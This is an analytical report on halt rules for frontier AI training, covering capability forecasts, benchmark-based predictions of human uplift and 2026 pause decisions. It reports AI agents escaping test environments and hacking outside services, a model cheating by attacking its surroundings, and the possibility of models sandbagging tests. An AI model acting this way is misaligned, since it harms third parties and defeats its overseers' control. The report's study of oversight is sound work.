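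The forecast for simple set-ups was far too low. It gave January 2028 as the date when they would reach even 90%. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports that the best model solved 76.8% of the problems with only a basic command line. By September, the leading score with a simple set-up was 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because their method ignored models that reason at length before answering, which soon became standard.

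They also underestimated hacking ability. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, gives scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Opus 4.6, which was out by early February 2026. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges, but Opus 4.6 would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five. The forecast was for a score of 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April.

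In a third forecast, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that agents would match human experts at AI research engineering around December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which fairly reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to base a halt on.

Release dates predicted frontier scores better than computation did in most of the comparisons, presumably because a date reflects every kind of progress at once. But a developer applying a halt rule needs to know what a particular run will produce before starting it, and a method based on dates would give the same answer for a small run and a huge one that finished on the same day.

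### Forecasts by people

Human forecasters can account for things a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method, but their record on AI and biology is poor so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments.

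Most participants in a survey, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 according to Wish Pittsburgh, did not expect a model to reach this level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. A halt rule based on the experts' typical capability forecast would have allowed every training run in 2025, even though they thought reaching this level would multiply the risk by five.

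Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the Active Site trial. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its results. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Predicting how much a model will help people is evidently a different problem from predicting its test scores.

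It is also unclear whose forecasts a halt rule should use. Superforecasters came closer than virologists on the Active Site trial, with a median forecast of 16% for the AI group against the virologists' 40%, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison. In an earlier tournament, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* (2026), superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. The superforecasters may just have been more sceptical both times, which made them more accurate on the laboratory trial but less accurate on AI progress.

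### Halting a run on the strength of a forecast

A forecast is the only evidence that could stop a training run before any part of the dangerous model exists. A rule based on forecasts would have to define an event that someone can later check, such as the finished model scoring above 80% on a named benchmark within three months of the end of training. It would also have to set the forecast probability of that event at which the developer must not start the run.

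The probability of danger that should trigger a halt depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. If a needless halt does harm K and training a dangerous model does harm D, halting is better when the probability of danger is above K/(K + D). If training the dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a needless halt, the trigger should be 5%. People will disagree about the ratio, but few would consider the harms equal, so a trigger of 50% is hard to defend.

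A low trigger also helps compensate for forecasters who underestimate AI. If superforecasters gave the advances in the earlier tournament an average probability of 9.7%, at most 39% of those advances can have received 25% or more, so a 25% trigger would have missed at least 61% of them.

The forecaster's uncertainty matters as much as the central estimate. Suppose the forecast score is 60% and the developer must not start training if the model has more than a 5% chance of scoring above 80%. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, about the typical error in Pimpale and colleagues' back-tests, that chance is roughly 2% and the developer can start. If the standard deviation is 20 points, which is closer to their two large misses, the chance is 16% and the developer has to wait. A developer could therefore start more runs by forecasting better, but also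 by claiming more certainty than the evidence supports.

Leaving the forecast entirely to the developer is risky. Its staff know the planned computation, the data and the results of small test runs, but they also want to train the model. Outsiders have less reason to understate its capabilities but usually lack the information. A sensible compromise might be to show the plans in confidence to a few independent forecasters and have the rule use the higher of their estimate and the developer's.

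Forecasters should also have a public record, scored in a way that rewards honesty. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.90 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

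A rule could require forecasters to name a benchmark score that the model has only a 2% chance of exceeding. Zhang, Jin and colleagues judged their curves with a measure that suits such forecasts, because it penalises each point of underestimation 49 times as heavily as a point of overestimation. If a forecaster names 70% and the model scores 80%, the penalty is 9.8, but if the model scores 60%, it is only 0.2. A forecaster who always named a very high score would avoid the large penalties, but the small ones would add up.

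Building such a record would take years if it covered only large training runs. A forecaster who correctly gives each run a 5% chance of danger should see about one dangerous model in 20 runs. Forecasting many benchmarks for every run would help, although one surprise in training would tend to affect them all. If the rule stops a run, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right, so the record would include mistaken clearances but leave out most mistaken halts. Forecasters could partly fill that gap by predicting other companies' models, whose results they will see whatever they forecast.

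Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to forecast a model's capabilities internally before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next level of danger. Anthropic wrote that these forecasts were "not hard commitments" and were only meant to inform people such as its executives and board. Only the regular tests of actual models could trigger a pause in training.

That was a reasonable choice in 2023. Anthropic admitted in the same document that it did not know how much larger a model would have to be to pose a significant risk of catastrophe, so a binding forecast would have had little evidence behind it. It would also have given staff a reason to keep the number low, depriving the board of an honest estimate. But a forecast with no consequences is easy to ignore, and the policy did not require anyone to publish the forecasts or check their accuracy afterwards.

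A company could instead use its forecasts to trigger measures less drastic than a halt. At a 5% chance of danger, it might have to finish its security upgrades before the run starts, test checkpoints twice as often and have a panel of experts ready for a planning trial. If the forecast was too high, the company would lose some money and staff time, and its forecasters would be under less pressure to keep their estimate below 5%.

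## Predicting human uplift from benchmark scores

A developer can get a benchmark score from a forecast made before training or from a quick test of a checkpoint. But a halt rule based on uplift depends on how much the model would help people, so someone has to work out whether 80% on a biology test means fivefold uplift or none. With a reliable way to convert scores to uplift, a developer could estimate uplift within hours at any point in a training run and decide whether to stop without waiting for a slow trial.

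### The proposed equation

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to learn the conversion from past trials. They worry that repeating a full human study too often during development could freeze a company's testing. Instead, they would fit a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others:

U ~ β1 × BM1 + β2 × BM2 + … + βn × BMn

U is the uplift ratio, and BM1 to BMn are a model's scores on n benchmarks. Each coefficient β is the amount by which predicted uplift rises when a model gains one point on the corresponding benchmark and its other scores stay the same. Researchers would choose the coefficients that bring predicted uplift as close as possible to measured uplift for models already tested in human trials.

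The equation also needs a constant, which the printed formula leaves out. A model that scored zero on every benchmark should have a predicted ratio of about 1, because it would be useless. Without a constant, its predicted ratio would be zero, which would mean that nobody who used it succeeded.

Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, one on biology and one on following instructions:

U = 1 + 0.015 × biology score + 0.005 × instruction score

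Suppose that a predicted uplift above 2.5 triggers a human trial.

| Invented model | Biology score | Instruction score | Predicted uplift | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last model tried on people | 40 | 60 | 1.9 | None |
| Minor update | 50 | 70 | 2.1 | Perhaps a spot check |
| New generation | 80 | 90 | 2.65 | Human trial |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this procedure for minor new versions of a model. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a threshold. A halt rule could go further and pause a training run when a checkpoint's predicted uplift reaches 2.5, resuming it only if a human trial finds acceptably low uplift.

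Any equation of this form has a serious flaw, which is that it limits how much uplift can be predicted. In the example, the highest possible prediction is an uplift of 3, for a model with perfect scores on both benchmarks. But Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect.

### High scores and little help in the laboratory

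Results from 2025 models show how hard it is to predict human uplift from benchmark scores. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties from the Virology Capabilities Test, according to METR. Active Site used scores on that test and two others to choose the models for its laboratory trial. The model group could use o3 from the first day, but did no better than the internet group on the main outcome.

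One of the other two benchmarks covered cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA. Cloning was the only one of the trial's five tasks in which the model group did worse, with 16% succeeding compared with 18%. The biggest gain was in cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on hands-on skill. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that a cloning benchmark predicts how much a model helps people with cloning.

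The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues used models from the same period and found far larger gains on most tasks. The table compares the two studies using ratios calculated from their published scores or success rates.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Uplift ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Biological coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
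| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Cell culture in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Very similar models therefore produced ratios from 0.8 to 5.4. An equation that contains only benchmark scores gives only one ratio for each model, so researchers would need a separate equation for each kind of task.

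The largest ratio in the table is for the Virology Capabilities Test itself. Beginners with models beat the experts, who averaged 22.2% without AI. So a model's high score on written questions was a good sign that it would help people answer such questions, but a poor guide to whether it would help them with lab work. Trained scientists may have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

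Even in computer-based tasks, uplift depends on what other resources people have. Participants showed no gain on the long virology task, probably because everyone received a published paper that explained the main method. That result deserves less weight than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

### The person in between

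Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores overstated the help beginners got in the laboratory partly because experts write the questions in technical language that beginners may not know. Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results.

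Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss on written questions. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 61% alone, while beginners using models scored 42%. Beginners beat the best model by 28% to 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, but a few participants had found some of the questions online, so that result is hard to trust.

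The loss may be greater with better models. *ChatBench* (2025) compares the accuracy of people using a model with the accuracy of the model alone. With GPT-4o, people did worse than the model on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%. If people improve on weak models but fall short of strong ones, uplift will rise more slowly than benchmark scores.

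Two experiments outside biology fitted something close to the proposed regression, but used training computation instead of benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave professional translators one of 13 models or no model. A tenfold increase in a model's training computation raised the translators' grades by 0.18 standard deviations and their speed by 12.3%. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, so an equation fitted to one group of people could be badly wrong for another.

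A second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. When the models did analytical tasks alone, each tenfold increase in computation raised their scores by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the best models scored above 6. People using the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without one. People using the strongest models therefore produced worse work than those models did alone.

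The participants did short online tasks for modest pay. Someone determined to build a weapon would have more reason to learn to use the model properly, so the flat line may understate the danger from stronger models. Still, an equation fitted to the translators' results would have predicted that better models improve people's work, while one fitted to the consultants' grades would have predicted no improvement.

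### What forecasters expected

People can also use their judgement to estimate uplift from benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows how accurately 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the share of each group in the Active Site trial that would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models | Implied uplift |
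| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The overall forecast was about five times the actual rate for the model group and nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts were between those of the other two groups of forecasters.

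Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, but their implied uplift was the closest, because they expected beginners to do quite well even without AI. Implied uplift is one median forecast divided by another, so it is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed. Still, the best forecasters of success rates may not be the best forecasters of uplift, and anyone designing a halt rule would have to score forecasters on whichever quantity the rule uses.

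If a rule had stopped training at a forecast of twofold uplift, the overall forecast would have triggered a halt in mid-2025, but the trial would not have confirmed the danger. Forecasters have also underestimated benchmark scores. If a forecast first predicts a planned run's score and then predicts uplift from that score, the two errors might cancel out, but nobody could know this in advance.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a surprisingly narrow range after a trial in which nine people succeeded. Forecasters may have put too much weight on one ambiguous result. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that newer models avoid several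 of the old mistakes, which is a reason to expect higher success rates than these.

### Few trials and little in common

Very little data exists for fitting an equation that predicts human uplift from benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Only five give an uplift ratio, four do not state how many people took part, and only one comes with published data.

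The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested several models in each of two exercises. In the exercise on planning how to acquire biological weapons, the ratio was 1.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 with Sonnet 4 and 2.5 with Opus 4. In the exercise on reconstructing a virus, it was 1.32 with Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. The more capable models helped more in both exercises, which is consistent with the assumption behind the regression.

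But Anthropic's earlier report on Sonnet 3.7 gave a ratio of 2.1 for a planning task. Sonnet 3.7 therefore has ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32, a much wider spread than the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The choice of task and participants seems to affect the ratio at least as much as a new generation of models does, so pooling results from different trials would mostly add noise.

Researchers don't agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI has used the word for improvements between versions of a model, while others use it for improvements in what people can do. It advises treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published studies and finds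 that their methods of analysis also differ, ranging from elaborate statistical models to simple counts of who passed.

The choice of outcome can change the ratio within a single trial. In the small Los Alamos trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues, the ratio was 3 after one attempt and, by their totals, 1.3 after two. The ratio is also infinite when nobody in the internet group succeeds, so the regression cannot use it. Researchers could avoid that problem by predicting the difference in success rates instead.

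The equation must also use only a few benchmarks, because there is so little data. Vaccaro and colleagues' table contains nine uplift ratios. An equation with eight benchmarks and a constant would have nine coefficients, enough to fit nine ratios perfectly even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift. METR adds that many benchmark scores rise and fall together across fields, so even with two or three benchmarks it would be hard to tell which one mattered.

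Benchmarks that models have nearly mastered would make the equation insensitive to further improvements in the models. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, these benchmarks include tests designed to capture practical laboratory skill. In the invented equation, a rise in the biology score from 96% to 98% adds only 0.03 to the predicted uplift, even if the newer model is far more useful to a beginner.

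Extrapolation is the most dangerous step, because a halt rule concerns models more capable than any tested in a trial. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models scoring 20, 40 and 60 on a benchmark gave uplift ratios of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7. A straight line fits all three ratios to within 0.07 and predicts a ratio of about 2.3 at a score of 100. A curve whose rise doubles with each further 20 points fits them exactly and predicts 4.1. Trials as imprecise as Active Site's could not show whether the line or the curve is right.

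This weakness would dominate any estimate made before training. If the forecast of the biology score is typically off by 8 points, the uplift predicted by the invented equation shifts by only 0.12. If the equation itself is typically off by 0.5, the combined error is about 0.51. Better forecasts of benchmark scores would hardly help until researchers had a better equation.

A halt rule would also make the scores harder to interpret, because developers would have a reason to keep them low on the benchmarks in the equation, for example by training the model to refuse those questions. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can also deliberately underperform in tests. A regulator could keep some questions secret and test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but would need the developer's cooperation.

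### Better predictors

Vaccaro and colleagues hope their approach will reward people for building benchmarks that predict uplift well. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but that some harder ones still separate models. Recent progress has been mostly on difficult tasks that may matter for real risks. An equation for predicting uplift could use only the scores on those tasks, at least until models master them too.

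Other benchmarks are becoming more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that require models to interpret raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from published figures may miss. The new benchmark should better predict how much a model helps people in the lab, but it still tests an AI agent without a beginner asking the questions.

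To account for how beginners use a model, researchers could give each new model the participants' real questions from the Active Site records, including the badly worded ones, and have experts or software grade the advice. This would take hours or days and would test new models in situations where older ones failed to help. It would not fully replace a trial, because someone who gets a better answer will ask different follow-up questions from those in the records.

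Researchers could then predict uplift from the reasons people fail, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. In Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis of the cloning task, 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded in the lab. If better advice had given such a plan to all 60 people in the model group who requested materials, about 25 people (32% of the group) might have finished instead of 12 (16%). Since 18% of the internet group finished, the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's would have risen from about 0.9 to 1.8.

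That estimate is probably optimistic, since people who plan well may also be better at practical work. Researchers can check each part of it separately, which is an advantage over a regression. If a later trial finds that nearly everyone plans correctly but few succeed in the lab, they will know which assumption was wrong.

### Testing the predictor

Vaccaro and colleagues call their equation a "surrogate", a term also used in medicine. A drug trial might measure blood pressure within weeks because strokes take years to appear. Blood pressure is then a surrogate endpoint, useful only if drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. Similarly, a benchmark would be a useful surrogate only if changes that raise or lower its score, such as new training data, also changed how much the model helps people. A correlation between scores and uplift in past models would not be enough.

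Researchers can test this only by fixing the equation in advance, predicting the uplift of a model that nobody has yet tested in a human trial, and then running the trial. As with forecasts of benchmark scores, the prediction should be an upper limit that the real value will rarely exceed. If the limit holds in all of 14 independent tests, researchers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 20% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 10% of the time would take 29 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails less than 5% of the time would take 59.

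According to METR's post, adding another model to a trial is straightforward after recruitment because most costs are fixed. Two trials a year with four models each would produce 32 tests in four years. Models in the same trial would share an internet group and a set of tasks, so these would count as fewer than 32 independent tests. Four years is also a long time in AI, and by the end the equation would have to predict uplift from models far more capable than those used to build it.

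Researchers could start faster by running one large trial with five generations of models, from weak to strong, and a single internet group. All the participants would do the same tasks, which would remove much of the noise from comparing different trials. Each group would need about 265 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in success from 55% to 70%, roughly the gain in cell culture. The six groups together would need nearly 1,600 people, about ten times as many as Active Site recruited. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard of significance for new claims, which would raise the number by about half.

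Predictions of human uplift from benchmark scores should have to meet a stricter standard than the one Vaccaro and colleagues propose for checking that a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one. They propose an R² above 0.25, which means that the predictions account for more than a quarter of the variation in results. Predictions that barely met this standard would have a typical error 87% as large as the error from guessing the average every time. That is far too weak for deciding whether to train a dangerous model, though it would be a respectable finding in psychology.

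Some trials should also test randomly chosen models with low predicted uplift. If researchers tested only the models that the equation predicted to be dangerous, they would find its false alarms but never its misses. Random checks would find misses slowly, though. If researchers tested one in five of the apparently safe models, a single dangerous one among them would have an 80% chance of going untested.

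## What companies and governments have acted on

Developers have had to decide how to handle dangerous models without a reliable way to predict uplift, usually before any long trial had finished. No company appears to have reported stopping a training run because of an uplift trial. Short trials have influenced which safeguards a model gets, but the pauses and delays in training so far had other causes.

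| Decision | Evidence behind it | Time the evidence took | What stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Biology tests and short planning trials | Ready by release | Nothing |
| OpenAI's "high" rating for biology, July 2025 | Biology tests | Ready by release | Nothing |
| OpenAI's first pause, summer 2026 | Its models hacked outside systems | None, since the harm had happened | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks |
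| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, August 2026 | Cyber tests and expert assessments | A few days | Work on Astra without strict enough security |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | A model gained limited internet access | None, since the breach had happened | Training of its most capable models, for about a month |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | General concern about the pace of progress | Not applicable | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks |

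### Biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of uplift trials affecting what a company did. Anthropic had not established that the model had passed its biological weapons threshold but could not rule this out, so it activated the stronger protections. It has since described this as its usual approach when a model is clearly close to a threshold and nobody can tell whether it has crossed it.

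The protections included classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the weights. It found these measures feasible at a reasonable cost, and the model went on sale the same day. Since the required security was in place, Anthropic broke no promise by continuing to train.

OpenAI took a similar route. In June 2025, as its models approached the "high" threshold for biology, it described the safeguards, outside testing and security controls it was adding (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as "high" in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

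In both cases, "we cannot rule it out" was enough to trigger safeguards, but neither company applied that standard to training. If they had, both would have stopped training in mid-2025 and would probably still have been waiting for an answer when the Active Site results came out in February 2026.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after some of its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by shutting off its frontier models in research work where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

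Astra, the model then approaching release, was not involved in the incident. OpenAI tested it over a few days in early August. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework, and it announced this the next day. A model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

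In response to this finding, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the pause may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks mainly because of damage that had already happened in the Hugging Face incident. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. But *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, connects the pause to the incident and to the need to secure the systems used for training.

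OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Because the run was for future versions of Astra, this was close to a halt on the next training run. Smaller-scale work on the existing model continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, three weeks after the Astra announcement, because its new safety and security requirements were in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

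Four days after the restart, OpenAI announced that Astra met the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's existing framework called for a halt at the critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI worked on the safeguards while it was still deciding whether Astra was critical, so by the time it confirmed that it was, it saw no further need to stop.

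Some of the evidence OpenAI gathered in those weeks was about behaviour. It built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model very hard tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. With its usual safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

The new protections failed about three weeks after the restart, when OpenAI's agents escaped a secure environment again. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company stopped training once more. OpenAI resumed about four weeks later, after what The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes as a security overhaul.

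These pauses show that a leading company can stop important training within days and start again within weeks. They also show that the condition for resuming matters. It is easy to check that new requirements are in place, but this does not establish that they are sufficient. A better condition might be that an outside team has tried and failed to break the new protections.

### Why cyber tests are quicker than biological ones

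OpenAI became worried about Astra within a few days and took less than four weeks to confirm its suspicion, whereas the practical work alone in a laboratory trial takes eight weeks. OpenAI could move faster partly because its critical cyber threshold concerns what a model can do without human guidance, so testers don't have to recruit anyone. Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns how much a model helps people with basic training, and measuring that directly requires human participants.

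Testers can also have a model attack a copy of real software, and a computer shows at once whether the attack worked. Biologists can't responsibly have volunteers make a dangerous virus, so they have to use harmless substitutes, wait for cells to grow, and then argue about how closely the substitute resembles the real thing.

Testing Astra still required some care. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the material in training. So it assembled 20 serious flaws, all disclosed between June and August, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and both attacks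 succeeded.

A cyber test can itself cause harm. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking one called ExploitGym. Anthropic later found that its models had also breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A written biology test carries no comparable risk. Developers who want very fast cyber results therefore need excellent containment before they start, which OpenAI evidently lacked in July.

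Cyber tests would be much slower if they measured what people can do with a model's help. To find out whether a beginner using Astra can do what previously took a skilled hacker, researchers would have to recruit beginners and give them time to work. Biology trials are slow partly because of laboratory work, which is specific to biology, and partly because they need human participants, which these cyber trials would need too.

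### Two defaults for uncertain evidence

Most of the disagreement about these decisions is over what a developer should do while it does not know whether a model is dangerous. It could halt training unless someone rules out the danger, or continue training until someone demonstrates it.

The argument for caution starts from how much harm each possible mistake would do. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks there is little risk of an extremely long halt, because people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits. If she is right on both points, waiting a few months for a trial would do little harm by comparison. A cautious default also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is usually the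 only party able to pay for better evidence.

There is a good case for the permissive default, because the evidence available quickly in biology is poor and a halt based on it could last a very long time. A rule halting every model that passed the quick biology tests would now stop every leading developer, and the Active Site result was too imprecise to justify letting them resume. The industry might have lost a year or more, along with the medical and scientific work AI would have done in that time, because of a danger that the best available trial did not find.

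Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks that mattered, but he thinks an extra year or two would be very useful now. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that a country might halt progress and have to resume later from a worse position.

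A quick test can still be good at clearing weak models, even if it is nearly useless for identifying dangerous ones. Anthropic describes its own biology tests in similar terms. Suppose that 10% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a quick test flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the harmless ones. A flagged model then has about a 12% chance of being dangerous, barely above the original 10%, while an unflagged model has a chance of under 3%.

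A 12% risk justifies a halt if training a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as halting needlessly, as in the earlier example. If it is only five times as bad, the cut-off rises to about 17%, so 12% is too low. A weak test barely changes the estimated risk, which may already have been high enough to justify a halt.

The two defaults also differ in what happens while a trial is unfinished. Suppose a developer begins a 12-week trial of its newest model on the day it wants to start its next training run, which will take 100 days. Under the cautious default, the developer waits 12 weeks and starts the run only if the result is reassuring and precise enough. Under the permissive default, it starts the run at once, and 16 days of training remain when the result arrives. By then, a checkpoint from the new run may already be more dangerous than the model in the trial.

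The permissive default also gives the developer little reason to seek an answer. It loses nothing if the trial is slow, and it benefits if the trial is too small to detect anything. A compromise would be to let training continue until a fixed date and stop it if the trial has not produced a clear result by then. The developer could keep training until that date, but could not gain more time by delaying the trial.

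When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used for running the monitored models, which is considerable, but the halts can be short because answers come quickly. No company has adopted the same rule for biological uplift, where halts would last months.

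Companies may also be unable to rule out danger. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises proposals that would require a company to stop development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe. He argues that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, so a rule meant to stop development by default might let companies carry on much as before, with official approval.

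That objection is very strong for models that might act against their developers' wishes. It is weaker for biological uplift, because a large trial could in principle show that a model gives beginners little help, and the developer would not then need to prove that its safeguards work. But as models improve, fewer will pass such a trial, and more developers will have to prove that their safeguards work.

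### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help solve the problem of acting alone. If one of its models reached a threshold, the company would install the required safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to do the same. That plan needed clear evidence, but the evidence for biology fell in a "zone of ambiguity", which Anthropic's long laboratory trial did not resolve. Because the company was unsure about its own model, it had a weak case for asking its rivals to stop.

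In February 2026 Anthropic gave two further reasons: governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, and the measures required at higher levels might be impossible for one company. According to a RAND report it cited on protecting model weights, security against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had kept its promise and reached those levels, it might have had to pause with no way to resume.

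GovAI also points out that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if doing so would lead to very costly measures or a pause, and ambiguous evidence makes it easy not to. A halt rule can therefore distort the evidence used to apply it. Having someone other than the developer judge the result would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the developer would still supply much of the information.

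GovAI's first reaction to the change was rather negative. It worried mainly that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release would attract much less attention. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and pointed out that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

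The change also weakened Anthropic's future security commitments. At higher capability levels, the company previously required itself to protect against theft by states. It now recommends that protection for the whole industry instead.

GovAI defends Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, saying the promise was weaker than many people believed. It had an escape clause, at first only for extreme emergencies and later for cases where a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. GovAI had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. GovAI concludes that dropping the promise openly was better than either, especially since Anthropic kept its existing protections and agreed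 to publish regular risk reports.

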